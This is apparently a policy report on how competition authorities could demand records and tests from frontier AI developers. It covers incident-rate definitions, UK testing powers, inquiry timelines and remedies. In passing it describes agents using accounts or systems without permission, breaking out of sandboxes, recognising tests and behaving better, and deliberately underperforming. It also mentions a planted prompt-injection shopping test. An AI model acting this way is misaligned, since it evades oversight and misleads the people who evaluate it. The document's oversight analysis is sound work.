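Experts also have to decide what the test measures. A model may answer exam questions about virology better than most graduates, but that doesn't show that a novice could produce a virus in a laboratory with its help. Researchers sometimes study this with an uplift trial, in which one group of novices attempts a task with the model and another with only the internet. For safety, they replace the dangerous steps with harmless ones, so people can still argue about whether the result would hold for the dangerous steps.

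### How competition authorities check answers

The simplest way for authorities to spot a false or incomplete answer is to use a standard template. If every company fills in the same spreadsheet, with the same units and dates, a missing month or an odd figure stands out.

The CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*, which covers its work on the largest technology companies, explains that officials may send a company their questions in draft. The company can then tell them that it doesn't hold a figure, or that it records it quarterly instead of monthly. This saves work on both sides and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it misunderstood the questions.

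Officials can also question a company's competitors, customers and suppliers. A wholesale price appears in both the buyer's and the seller's books, so a seller who reports a false price risks being contradicted by the buyer. The CMA can demand the metadata of electronic documents, which shows who wrote a file and when anyone changed it. Officials can then ask, for example, why a company's risk assessment has a creation date three days after the product launch.

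Penalties give companies a reason to answer carefully, but an authority can impose them only if it discovers that an answer was false. For example, when Facebook sought approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information. Facebook said the errors were not intentional.

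Facebook made a false statement about what its technology could do, and an overseer of frontier AI would also ask developers about capabilities. The Commission discovered the falsehood because Facebook later used the technology in public. If a developer wrongly denied that an unreleased model could break into other companies' servers, there might be no product launch to show that the denial was false.

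The European Commission can collect documents itself instead of relying on a company's answer, as it did in the surprise inspections that opened its pharmaceuticals inquiry in January 2008. Inspectors could find what the Commission wanted because the papers on patents, lawsuits and settlements between makers of original and generic medicines already existed.

### What still works when customers can't see the risk

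Templates and draft questions would help with AI. Sharing a draft test needs more care than sharing a draft questionnaire, because a developer that sees the tasks in advance could train its model on them. Officials could send developers the method for comment and keep the tasks secret until the day of the test.

Checking a developer's answers against other people's would lose the most value, because outsiders rarely see a near miss inside a laboratory. But some outsiders hold part of the evidence. A cloud provider knows how much computing power a developer used and when, and outside evaluators keep their own results. If an agent reached another organisation's server, that organisation may have logs of its own. Hugging Face could have checked much of what OpenAI reported about the breach of July 2026, but nobody outside OpenAI could have done so if the sandbox had contained the agent.

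Inspections would work for logs and messages, because an inspector could copy them before anyone altered or deleted them. The inspection team would need someone who could interpret them.

Officials can check some claims about AI by having a second team repeat the test, provided the developer has kept the model and the tasks. This has no real equivalent for prices, because past sales cannot be rerun. A score that nobody else can reproduce, even roughly, needs an explanation. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers should hand over the code and data behind their evaluations, which would make the tests much easier to repeat.

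### The British power to require a test

British law already lets the CMA make a company run a test. Under section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024), the CMA can require a person to "perform a specified demonstration or test". It can also make them generate information, keep information they wouldn't otherwise keep, or vary their usual conduct towards some or all of their users. The power, which is in *Part 1 Digital Markets* of the Act, took effect on 1 January 2025.

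In its guidance, the CMA says it might use the power, for example, to ask a company to show how an algorithm works, or to run field trials of it and report the results. It would first consider whether the test would provide important evidence, whether the company could feasibly run it, and whether the cost would be proportionate. It would also expect to discuss a draft with the company.

Whether new tests are feasible depends partly on whether the company already has testing facilities and whether officials can judge the results against clear measures. Frontier developers have the facilities, since they test their models constantly. Clear measures exist for some abilities, such as finding a known flaw in software, but are harder to agree on for deception.

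Such a test could be useful for Google's search engine, for example. In June 2026 the CMA required Google to rank search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI search features (*Google search fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026). To check compliance, the CMA could make Google repeat a thousand searches after changing only who appeared to own certain pages, and report how the rankings changed. Documents may not reveal such bias, because a system can favour some sites without any engineer having decided that it should.

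As far as is publicly known, the CMA has not yet ordered a test under section 69, although it could have done so privately. Anyone who cites the power as a model for AI oversight is therefore relying on the wording of the statute and the CMA's plans.

The power is also limited to the CMA's digital markets functions, which centre on companies with "strategic market status". Under section 2 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, such a company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity linked to the UK, and meets a turnover condition. By March 2026 the CMA had made three designations, covering Google and Apple, and in October it proposed to designate Microsoft for its business software (the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)).

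The CMA can demand a test from other companies, including small ones, if the result is relevant to this work. But it would struggle to explain how a model's ability to help make a weapon is relevant to whether Google dominates search.

Under section 71, officials can insist on watching a test only after a company has failed to comply with an earlier requirement, and only if the company is designated or under investigation for breaking the regime's rules. They can demand access to services and information outside the UK, but not to premises, equipment or people there, so they would probably have to watch an American developer's test remotely.

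Section 79 may suit AI better. It lets the CMA appoint a "skilled person" to report on a company at the company's expense, or have the company choose the expert, subject to the CMA's approval. The company must give the expert reasonable help, including access to its services and information, even if it has always complied with its obligations. An experienced AI evaluator could test a model under this power, so the CMA would not need to build its own laboratory. The section applies only to companies that the CMA has designated or is investigating under the digital markets regime, so it has the same narrow purpose as section 69.

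### The proposal to extend it

In January 2026 the British government proposed to extend the testing power to the CMA's other competition and consumer work. *Refining our competition regime*, from the Department for Business and Trade, argues that officials may need several rounds of written questions to understand an algorithm, and that written answers sometimes fail to show what it does. Under the proposal, the CMA could require a company to produce simulated results or data it did not already hold, and CMA experts could observe an algorithm under set conditions. The Department names the Enterprise Act among the laws whose existing powers fall short, so the extended power would probably cover market studies.

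The CMA supported the change and said it should not apply only to algorithms. The wider scope matters because many AI safeguards depend on people. An authority that could test only algorithms might learn that the monitoring software raises an alarm, but not whether anyone responds to it at night.

An extension to consumer law could cover some AI safety questions without mentioning safety. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026) said the same day that consumer protection law applies to such products. With the extended power, officials could set Muse shopping tasks, plant instructions in some of the web pages telling it to overspend, and make Meta report what it bought. Testing whether an AI system helps with biological weapons would still be hard to justify as consumer protection.

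It is unclear whether the proposal will become law. The government's May summary of the Competition Reform Bill did not mention it, although Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead further UK competition reforms to proceed under competition reform* cautions against reading too much into the omission.

Companies disliked the power from the start. In 2024 Amazon, which had reason to think the CMA might one day designate it, called the power to require tests and changes of conduct "unprecedented". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, made the fullest case against extending the power in its response to the 2026 consultation. ICLE argues that Parliament designed the power for a handful of very large companies, and that no comparable jurisdiction has extended such a power to general competition enforcement. It also worries about small businesses that use bought-in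 software and lack the data to test it.

This worry is reasonable for a chain of hairdressers with a pricing app, but it has little force for frontier developers, which are few, well funded and already running similar tests. The lack of foreign precedent is also less striking for AI than for pricing software, because the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models under a separate law.

ICLE also worries that trade secrets could leak. It points to confidential Microsoft plans that accidentally appeared on a public court server in 2023, during US proceedings over its purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard. A leak of a frontier model's weights would be far worse. But a test can avoid most of this risk because the developer can run the model on its own computers and give officials only the results, so in this respect a test may be safer than a demand for documents.

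ICLE's doubts about expertise and realism are harder to answer. It says competition authorities are not equipped to oversee algorithms across the economy, and contrasts them with the specialist regulators that oversee tests of trading software, medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Paul, Weiss' *UK CMA updates and consolidates guidance on its wide reaching markets regime* (2026) describes guidance under which the CMA can appoint expert panels for its market work. But a panel that meets occasionally can't replace staff who run tests every week. ICLE adds that results from tests under artificial conditions may bear little resemblance to real behaviour, which is a serious problem for AI models in particular.

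### A model order to seven developers

Suppose a legislature gave an authority the power to demand both records and tests on AI safety, and the authority sent the same order to seven frontier developers. It would need to define its terms before it asked anything:

- A **model** is any AI model that the company operates, whether or not it has released it.
- An **agent task** is one assignment that a model carries out with access to tools, from the first instruction until it stops.
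- A **boundary event** is any occasion on which a model used, or tried to use, a system, account or file that it had no permission to use. It counts even if a safeguard stopped it and nobody suffered harm.

Eight questions, covering the previous six months, could then follow.

| Question | What would answer it | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which models did your staff use before release, or without any release, and from what date? | Existing records | Cloud providers' records and internal access logs |
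| 2. What were the results and exact conditions of every test for help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or evasion of human control? | Existing records | Outside evaluators' files |
| 3. What caused your ten most serious boundary events, and what did you do about them? | Existing records | Metadata, and logs of any outside organisation affected |
| 4. How many boundary events occurred in testing, internal use and customer use, and how many did a safeguard stop? | A count under the common definition | An outside expert recounts a random sample |
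| 5. How many agent tasks did your models carry out in each setting, how many did you review, and how did you choose them? | A count under the common definition | Computing records and review logs |
| 6. For how many hours was each safeguard switched off or not working? | A count under the common definition | System logs |
| 7. How often does your most capable model complete each of 200 set tasks? | A new test | Officials watch some runs and repeat others |
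| 8. How many times can an outside team get past that model's safeguards in 100 hours? | A new test | The team reports directly to the authority |

A developer that keeps good records could answer the first three questions mainly by finding and copying existing files. The next three would take more work because, although the raw material is in the logs, each company has probably sorted it by its own definitions, if at all. One company may record an event only when a model gets into a forbidden system, while another records every attempt. Staff would have to reclassify the log entries.

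Reclassification leaves room for honest disagreement. If a model tries a password it found in an old email, it has clearly tried to use an account without permission. But if an engineer had told it to "do whatever it takes to finish", the company might say the model had permission. Officials could attach 20 worked examples to the order and ask each company to flag the cases it found difficult. The companies' counts would then be more consistent, and officials would learn where the definition was weak.

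Each developer should run the test in question 7 twice. In the first run, every developer would use the same tools and allow 20 attempts at each task, so that officials could compare the results. But tools that suit one model may handicap another, so in the second run each developer would use the setup it thinks works best. This would give a better idea of what a determined user could achieve.

With 200 tasks, 20 attempts at each and seven developers, even the common version would give officials 28,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one official more than 4,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The authority would have to read a sample and use software to search the rest, so it should decide in advance which results a human must read.

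Testing can also cause the kind of harm the authority is investigating, unlike a demand for records. A hacking test ordered by a regulator could cause a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, whereas an order to produce price lists can't cause price fixing. The authority would need to specify how the developer isolates the model and who can stop the test. It should also avoid using the British power to vary a company's conduct to see what happens when real users get a model without a safeguard. That is more dangerous than showing some shoppers a different web page for a week, which is usually harmless.

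### Two incident rates that mislead

The answers to question 4 mean little without the answers to question 5. Suppose Developer A publishes a rate of 10 boundary events per million and Developer B publishes a rate of 150 per million, so B looks 15 times worse.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary events found | 60 | 45 |
| Denominator in the published rate | 6,000,000 sessions of all kinds | 300,000 agent tasks |
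| Published rate, per million | 10 | 150 |
| Agent tasks | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| Rate per million agent tasks | 500 | 150 |
| Agent tasks reviewed | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Rate per million reviewed tasks | 500 | 1,500 |

A divided its events by all its sessions, most of which were ordinary conversations where the model had no tools and couldn't have got into another system. Dividing each company's events by its number of agent tasks instead gives A a rate more than three times B's.

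But A reviewed all its agent tasks, while B reviewed only one in ten. If B chose those tasks at random, its 45 events came from 30,000 tasks, and its rate is 1,500 per million, three times A's. If B instead reviewed the tasks that its software had flagged as suspicious, 1,500 is probably too high, because events would be rarer in the other 270,000 tasks. Assuming that reviewers noticed every event in the tasks they read, B's true rate is at least 150 per million. Officials can't tell which developer has the higher rate until they know how B chose its sample.

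Publishing the rates would also give companies an incentive to lower them without making their models safer. A company could do this by counting more harmless conversations or by reviewing fewer tasks. To prevent this, the authority would need to specify the denominator as well as a common definition of an incident, and ask how thoroughly each company looked for incidents.

Even a rate per reviewed task doesn't prove that one model is safer than another. A's agents might edit documents while B's manage servers, where they have many more chances to do something forbidden. Officials could ask for separate figures for each kind of work, but with only a few dozen events per company, many of the groups would be too small to compare.

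### Models that recognise a test

In 2026, developers and government testers found that leading models often noticed signs of a test and mentioned them in their reasoning. This weakens the evidence from tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of tests and follows the rule in all of those. In the other 20% it behaves as usual, so it breaks the rule in 2% of tests overall (10% of 20%). Officials who knew that the model had recognised 80% of tests could divide 2% by the remaining 20% to get the true rate. But they can see only the cases in which the model mentioned its suspicion. If it did so in half of all tests, they would divide 2% by the remaining 50% and estimate a rate of 4%, less than half the true rate.

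Bad test results are usually more informative than good ones. If a model breaks out of a sandbox, officials know that it can, whether or not it thought the situation was real. They know less about how often it would do so in real use, because a model might also be more willing to break the rules in a system that looks fake. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model could also deliberately do badly. Evaluators can partly guard against this by training the model further on similar tasks and checking whether its score suddenly jumps.

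Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. An evaluator can copy a task that an agent carried out last month and change one detail, instead of inventing a scenario such as a three-person office with an easily found password file. An authority would find this difficult to do alone, because the material belongs to the developer and may contain customers' data. The authority could specify the change and let the developer, or an outside expert, apply it to the developer's own tasks.

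Records of ordinary use therefore have an advantage over tests, though they can't show what a model would do in a situation it hasn't met. Officials could compare each developer's answers to questions 4 and 7. If a company's internal logs showed 500 boundary events per million tasks, officials would expect only about two in 4,000 test runs, so the results wouldn't conflict if the model never stepped outside its permissions in those tests. But if the logs showed 5,000 per million, officials would expect about 20. Finding none would then suggest that the model had recognised the tests or that the tasks were too easy, and the logs would deserve more weight.

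## Whether an inquiry can finish before the harm

Many market inquiries take a year or more, while frontier developers release new models several times a year. An inquiry will rarely finish in time to affect a particular release, and even a reliable test result loses much of its value once the developer has replaced the model. However, an inquiry could still improve how developers test and use later models.

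### How long inquiries take

The table compares four finished inquiries with the legal time limits in Britain. The dates of the foundation model review come from the CMA, and those of the social media study from Digital Policy Alert's *Closed FTC Inquiry on Data Protection of Social Media*. The British limits are in the CMA's *Markets regime Guidance* (2026).

| Inquiry | Start | Report | Time taken |
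|---|---|---|---|
| CMA review of foundation models | 4 May 2023 | 18 September 2023 | 4.5 months |
| FTC study of AI partnerships | January 2024 | 17 January 2025 | About 12 months |
| EU sector inquiry into e-commerce | 6 May 2015 | 10 May 2017 | 24 months |
| FTC study of social media and video streaming | 14 December 2020 | 19 September 2024 | 45 months |
| Any UK market study | Market study notice | Final report | Up to 12 months |
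| Any UK market investigation | Decision to open it | Final report | Up to 18 months, or 24 with an extension |

The CMA was quickest, but it relied on voluntary answers and left out most questions about safety.

The FTC used the same power for both of its studies, but the one of nine social media and streaming companies took almost four times as long as the one of five companies' AI partnerships. It was also broader, covering how the companies collected personal data, chose advertisements, used algorithms and affected children and teenagers. By the time staff reported, ChatGPT had been available for nearly two years.

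FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya welcomed the report but acknowledged that civil society groups, journalists and security researchers had already reached similar conclusions (*Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, 2024). These outsiders could study social media while the FTC was working because they could use the apps. They can't use a model that a developer keeps for internal use, so a slow study of such models would leave the public with very little information in the meantime.

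Britain once had no time limit for market studies and allowed 24 months for market investigations. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013) set limits for every stage, but the CMA could still take 36 months to reach its final findings if it ran a full market study and then a market investigation with an extension. It would then have up to ten more months to put remedies into effect.

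### Where the months go

In the partnerships study, companies kept sending information for about six months after the 45-day deadline. That was longer than the roughly four months staff then took to finish the report, deal with confidential material and obtain the commissioners' vote.

Some of the work also comes before the official start date, because officials have to draft the questions and get them approved before they send an order. For the FTC's study of patent companies, approval by the White House budget office took most of a year.

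Negotiations with companies over the questions can delay the whole study, because an authority that wants to compare companies must either wait for the slowest one or publish an incomplete comparison. If six AI developers agree on what counts as an incident and a seventh holds out for a narrower definition, the other six developers' answers may go unused for weeks.

Consultation takes time too. In a British market study, the CMA publishes the proposed scope, invites comments and usually offers companies a "teach-in", a meeting where they explain how their business works. It often publishes an interim report and must read the responses before it can finish. It has cut back some of this work, no longer routinely publishing working papers and often ending its search for evidence on a point once it has persuasive evidence.

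An authority could save a few months by skipping consultation on its draft report, but this would be risky in an AI inquiry. A developer that saw the draft would quickly notice if officials had calculated its incident rate using the wrong number of tasks. Without this check, the authority might publish a misleading ranking of companies and spend the following months defending it.

### Apple's challenge to the CMA's timetable

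Time limits protect companies from endless inquiries, but they also give companies a basis for challenging inquiries in court. On 15 June 2021 the CMA opened a market study of phones and tablets and the operating systems, app stores and browsers that run on them. Under the law at the time, the CMA had six months to propose a market investigation and 12 months to finish the study.

In December 2021 the CMA published an interim report of nearly 450 pages on its concerns about Apple and Google, but decided not to open an investigation. It expected the government to introduce a new digital markets law soon, and thought that law's powers would suit the problem better.

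The government took longer than expected. In June 2022 the CMA proposed an investigation after all, and on 22 November it opened one into mobile browsers and cloud gaming. Apple challenged the decision, arguing that the CMA could decide whether to investigate only once, within the time limits, and had already done so. The Competition Appeal Tribunal agreed in March 2023, reasoning that companies that had already gone through a market study were "entitled to be left alone".

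In November 2023 the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the tribunal's ruling (*CMA v Apple*). Lord Justice Green wrote that the CMA had a separate power to open an investigation if it reasonably suspected a competition problem, and that the deadlines for market studies did not restrict that power. He rejected the idea that an authority may investigate a company only once. Lord Justice Arnold was more hesitant, because the deadlines did apply on a literal reading of the statute. The CMA's lawyer accepted that companies could challenge the CMA if it used the separate power purely to get round the deadlines.

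After winning the appeal, the CMA restarted its investigation in January 2024 and published its final report in March 2025, almost 45 months after opening the market study. The lawsuit accounted for less than a year of this, and the CMA also lost time waiting for a law that did not arrive.

Parliament has since removed the six-month steps but kept the 12-month limit, as the amended section in Better Regulation's *Market studies and the making of decisions to refer* (2024) shows. According to the CMA's guidance, if the CMA finishes a market study and decides against an investigation, it must now wait two years before opening one into the same matter, unless there has been a "material change in circumstances".

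A much more capable AI model looks like a material change, but a developer could argue that competition in the market works as it did before and that a better product is not a new circumstance. Even if the developer lost, the dispute could last until after the model had been replaced.

### How far AI moves during a study

METR measures progress in AI by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it, and then calculates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. It calls this length the agent's 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

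In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 5 hours and 20 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

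An official planning a study can use this figure to estimate how much the models will change before the report comes out:

growth during the study = 2^(length of study ÷ doubling time)

If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold (2^(12 ÷ 3.6)) during a 12-month study. If the best models can do 40-hour tasks at the start, they would be able to do 400-hour tasks, or ten weeks of work, by the end.

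The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196 days for those released since 2019.

| Length of study | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if it takes 131 days | Growth if it takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 2.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 6.9 times | 3.6 times |
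| 18 months | 32 times | 18 times | 6.9 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 48 times | 13 times |

The 24-month figures are weak forecasts because they assume a very fast trend will continue for two more years. The 12-month figures are easier to believe because a similar increase has just happened, from 5 hours and 20 minutes to a 40-hour week (7.5 times) in about a year, although METR changed its set of tasks in between.

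The horizons are uncertain. In METR's January task set, people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

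The doubling time appears more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month figure were off by 10% in either direction, horizons would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 over a 12-month study. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

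A horizon ten times longer also does not make a model ten times more capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agents do worse on messier work. Still, breaking into a well-defended network is a long software task, and an authority that tested a company's model for this ability in January would know little about what the company's best model could do in December.

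METR can measure a model's horizon much faster than an authority can finish a study. One evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, including the time to fix broken tasks and check for cheating. A study could therefore include new test results until shortly before publication. But METR doesn't cover every model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models it had no figure for.

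### Evidence that dates and evidence that lasts

Test scores go out of date quickly, especially low ones. If a model could break into a company's network in January, the developer's next model probably can too, so the old score remains useful as a minimum. But a failure in January is only weak evidence that the next model would fail.

Evidence about safeguards can come to understate or overstate how well they work. A developer may fix a weakness the day after reporting it, or someone may discover a trick that defeats a safeguard that had passed every test. An authority that publishes such results a year later could warn people about a weakness that has been fixed and miss one discovered since.

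Other facts change more slowly because they concern the company rather than the model. They include who can stop a release, how the company rewards managers for launching on time, and what happens after an engineer reports a problem. Suppose a developer had five serious incidents last year, and in three of them the report took 40 days to reach anyone with the power to switch the model off. Replacing the model would not shorten that delay. An official reading this finding a year later would still have good reason to ask whether the company had fixed the problem.

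The FTC's social media study supports this view. Staff found that the companies' reliance on targeted advertising gave them an incentive to collect as much personal data as possible, to the detriment of users' privacy. The finding was still useful after 45 months because most of the companies still earned their money the same way, whereas a list of each app's settings from December 2020 would have been mainly of historical interest.

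Contracts usually last, but they can change suddenly. The FTC's partnerships report of 17 January 2025 described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Four days later, Microsoft announced that it had given up exclusivity over new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal.

An authority with a year for its inquiry could begin with questions about management, incentives and contracts, because these take longest to answer and the answers stay useful. It could ask for test scores at the start, in case they reveal something urgent, and again shortly before it publishes its report.

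### Ways to shorten the lag

Officials can act before the final report is published. In the partnerships study, the first answers were due about ten months before publication, so FTC staff could have acted on an alarming answer in the meantime. An authority studying frontier AI could set a shorter deadline for the few questions whose answers might reveal an immediate danger, and give companies longer to answer the rest.

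Interim reports inform the public before an inquiry ends. The European Commission published its first findings on geo-blocking in March 2016, less than 11 months into the e-commerce inquiry and nearly 14 months before the final report. The CMA's interim report on phones came after six months. Interim reports can also prompt new evidence, because they give companies and their critics something specific to respond to.

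Asking the same companies the same questions repeatedly would be a bigger improvement. The first round would be slow because officials and companies would have to settle the definitions, but later rounds could reuse them. Section 6(b) already lets the FTC require annual reports.

The age of the figures matters more than the length of the inquiry. In a 12-month study, test scores that companies supply after 45 days are 10.5 months old when the public sees them. If the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the best models can by then handle tasks about 7.5 times as long. If developers instead report every quarter, one month after the quarter ends, and the authority publishes a month later, the figures are two months old at publication. The best models can then handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as at the end of the quarter. Just before the next publication,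 the figures are five months old and the tasks are 2.6 times as long.

Australia has tried a standing inquiry, though on a slower schedule. In February 2020 its government directed the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) to examine digital platform services for five years and report every six months. The ACCC could compel answers throughout. It delivered ten reports, the first on private messaging in September 2020 and the last in March 2025.

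The arrangement let the ACCC keep its staff and knowledge from one report to the next, and add subjects that hardly anyone had considered in 2020. In 2021 it examined how search engines become the default on people's devices, and in 2024 it returned to search, when it could look at the effect of generative AI. But although the ACCC reported every six months, it generally chose a different subject each time, including app stores, online marketplaces, social media and data brokers, so it didn't produce new figures on each service that often.

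A standing inquiry into frontier AI would need to repeat a small set of questions every time, alongside its changing subjects. It could also require new answers whenever a developer began using a much more capable model internally, so that a company couldn't start and finish an important phase of testing between two reporting dates.

Earlier recommendations would not necessarily make governments act sooner. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission recommended new competition rules for large platforms in the fifth report of its digital platform services inquiry, in September 2022, and was still recommending them in the inquiry's last report.

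Companies would object to the extra work. Copenhagen Economics' *Market investigation tools* (2026) notes complaints from industry bodies that market investigations add uncertainty and impose a substantial burden, often for several years. This is a fair complaint about broad inquiries in which the authority repeatedly requests new documents. A fixed quarterly form is easier to plan for, and a developer can build software to fill in much of it. A handful of wealthy companies would have to complete the form, and the work should stay manageable if the authority doesn't add questions each quarter.

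### Acting early or late

Ferguson objected to the FTC's partnerships report because he thought a quick study of three deals couldn't support predictions about a whole industry. An authority that studies AI early may choose the wrong questions, mistake a temporary shortage for a lasting problem or recommend rules for a product that soon disappears.

Competition authorities have a strong reason to take this risk. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, argued in The New York Times in May 2023 that policy choices in the 2000s had helped a few technology companies gain enormous power, and that governments faced a similar choice over AI. In July 2024 the heads of the American, British and EU competition authorities drew on their experience with digital markets in a joint statement on AI, which committed them to addressing risks before the harm became entrenched or irreversible. A year later the G7 authorities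 agreed that they needed timely and flexible ways to enforce competition law.

Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), which reflects on a discussion among British competition specialists, acknowledges that many people consider the authorities' response to the first digital platforms slow and ineffective. But its economists, whose consultancy often advises companies in competition cases, point out that we can't judge the danger of acting too early this time from the fact that authorities acted too late last time. They favour studying AI before acting, and praise authorities for starting that study early.

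An authority can study a market early without regulating it early, and most of the objections apply to early regulation. A study that finds nothing takes up some of the companies' staff time, while a wrong rule may distort the market for years. Authorities can also make an early study easier to revise. Japan's competition authority labelled its report on generative AI "ver. 1.0", so readers can see that it isn't final.

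However, studying an industry before acting works less well when the harm can't be undone. A government can sometimes break up a company that became too powerful during an inquiry, but it can't recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. If officials learn early in the inquiry that a developer has left its weights poorly protected, they should warn the company that week, even if they need another ten months to understand the rest of the industry.

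Early studies of dangerous abilities also risk false reassurance. Developers will criticize a report that exaggerates a danger, and they have the data to correct it, but a report that finds a model harmless may go unchallenged and remain in circulation after the developer has released a far more capable model. An authority could reduce this risk by stating which version it tested and when, and by withdrawing the finding once the developer starts using a successor.

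## From findings to binding remedies

Even if an authority publishes its findings early, developers don't have to act on them unless someone can order them to. Of the four tools compared at the start, only the UK market investigation can end in such an order.

Other European countries have adopted similar powers, which Copenhagen Economics calls market investigation tools. Britain has had one the longest, since 2003, so it has the most experience of what happens after the findings.

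### How a UK market investigation reaches an order

1. The CMA's board refers a market for investigation if it reasonably suspects a competition problem. Regulators of particular industries, such as Ofcom for communications, can also make a reference.

2. The chair of the CMA's panel forms an independent group to run the investigation. The panel consists of about 30 people from outside the CMA's staff, whom the business secretary appoints. Each group has at least three of them, according to the CMA (2016). The board can suggest what the group should examine but can't tell it what to conclude.

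3. The group decides whether any feature of the market has an "adverse effect on competition". It compares the market with one that works reasonably well, not with a textbook ideal. At least two-thirds of the group must agree before the CMA can impose a remedy, so two dissenters can block one in a group of five.

4. The group looks for a remedy that would be effective and proportionate. If two remedies would work equally well, it should choose the less burdensome. It can also consider any benefits that customers would lose.

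5. A company that objects can go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which checks whether the CMA acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. The tribunal can cancel a decision and send it back to the CMA, but can't substitute its own view of the market.

The people who first suspected a problem therefore don't decide whether it exists. In a speech to the Law Society, the panel's chair, Martin Coleman (2022), said that members learn from their first training to challenge the views of CMA staff. He thought their position outside the management hierarchy helped them avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

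### Airports and banks

BAA owned several British airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted near London. This was legal, but airports with the same owner have little reason to compete for airlines. In 2009 the Competition Commission, which then carried out market investigations, ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and Edinburgh.

BAA challenged the decision. The tribunal ruled for BAA because a member of the inquiry group had advised a pension fund with links to a potential buyer, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2010. BAA did not sell Stansted until 2013, four years after the order.

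In a 2016 evaluation, the CMA found benefits in airport fees, service quality, passenger numbers and cost efficiency, along with some unintended consequences, according to a summary by Copenhagen Economics. Passenger numbers would probably have grown anyway as the economy recovered from the financial crisis, and the CMA was judging its predecessor's work. Still, few inquiries of any kind get a detailed review of whether their remedies worked, and the law doesn't require the CMA to conduct one.

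The CMA completed its investigation of retail banking in 2016. It found that many customers rarely compared current accounts, so banks had little reason to compete hard for them. It used surveys and behavioural research to find out why customers rarely did so. One of its remedies required the largest banks to let customers share their account data securely with other companies, a system called open banking. A budgeting app, for example, can show a customer's accounts at three banks on one screen.

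The Department for Business and Trade credits the order with helping new financial technology companies challenge established banks. This is weaker evidence than the airports evaluation, because new companies can enter a market without making most customers more willing to shop around. Open banking has also needed far more supervision than the sale of an airport. The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, its March 2026 response to the government's reform proposals, acknowledges that the move to a permanent framework has taken time because it required legislation and long discussions with industry and regulators.

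Most remedies for AI risks would be closer to open banking, which needed continuing supervision, than to the one-off sale of an airport. If an authority ordered developers to monitor their agents, someone would have to specify what counts as monitoring, check that it still worked on new models and settle disputes about it for years.

### When the inquiry ends in a recommendation

An authority with the power to impose a remedy may choose not to use it, as the CMA did after investigating cloud services, which supply much of the computing power for AI.

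Ofcom began studying the cloud market in 2022 and referred it to the CMA on 5 October 2023. Nearly 22 months later, an independent group concluded that competition was not working well, according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025). The market was highly concentrated. The law firm Mills & Reeve lists the large market shares of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the features the group found harmful.

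Commenting on the provisional decision, the law firm Travers Smith noted in *Cloud services* that the group could have considered using the CMA's market investigation remedies. The group instead recommended that the CMA investigate whether to designate the two companies under its newer digital markets powers, the outcome recorded on the CMA's official case page, *Cloud services market investigation*. The group's reason, quoted by Computer Weekly, was that designation would allow "targeted and bespoke interventions".

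On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to prioritise those investigations, a decision the law firm Macfarlanes called a surprise (Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*). The board instead opened one into Microsoft's business software. For cloud services, it relied on steps by Microsoft and Amazon to address egress fees (charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud) and to make their services work better with rivals'. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes these commitments as non-binding. The board planned to review progress after six months, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software*, but as of early December 2026 there is no sign of a published result.

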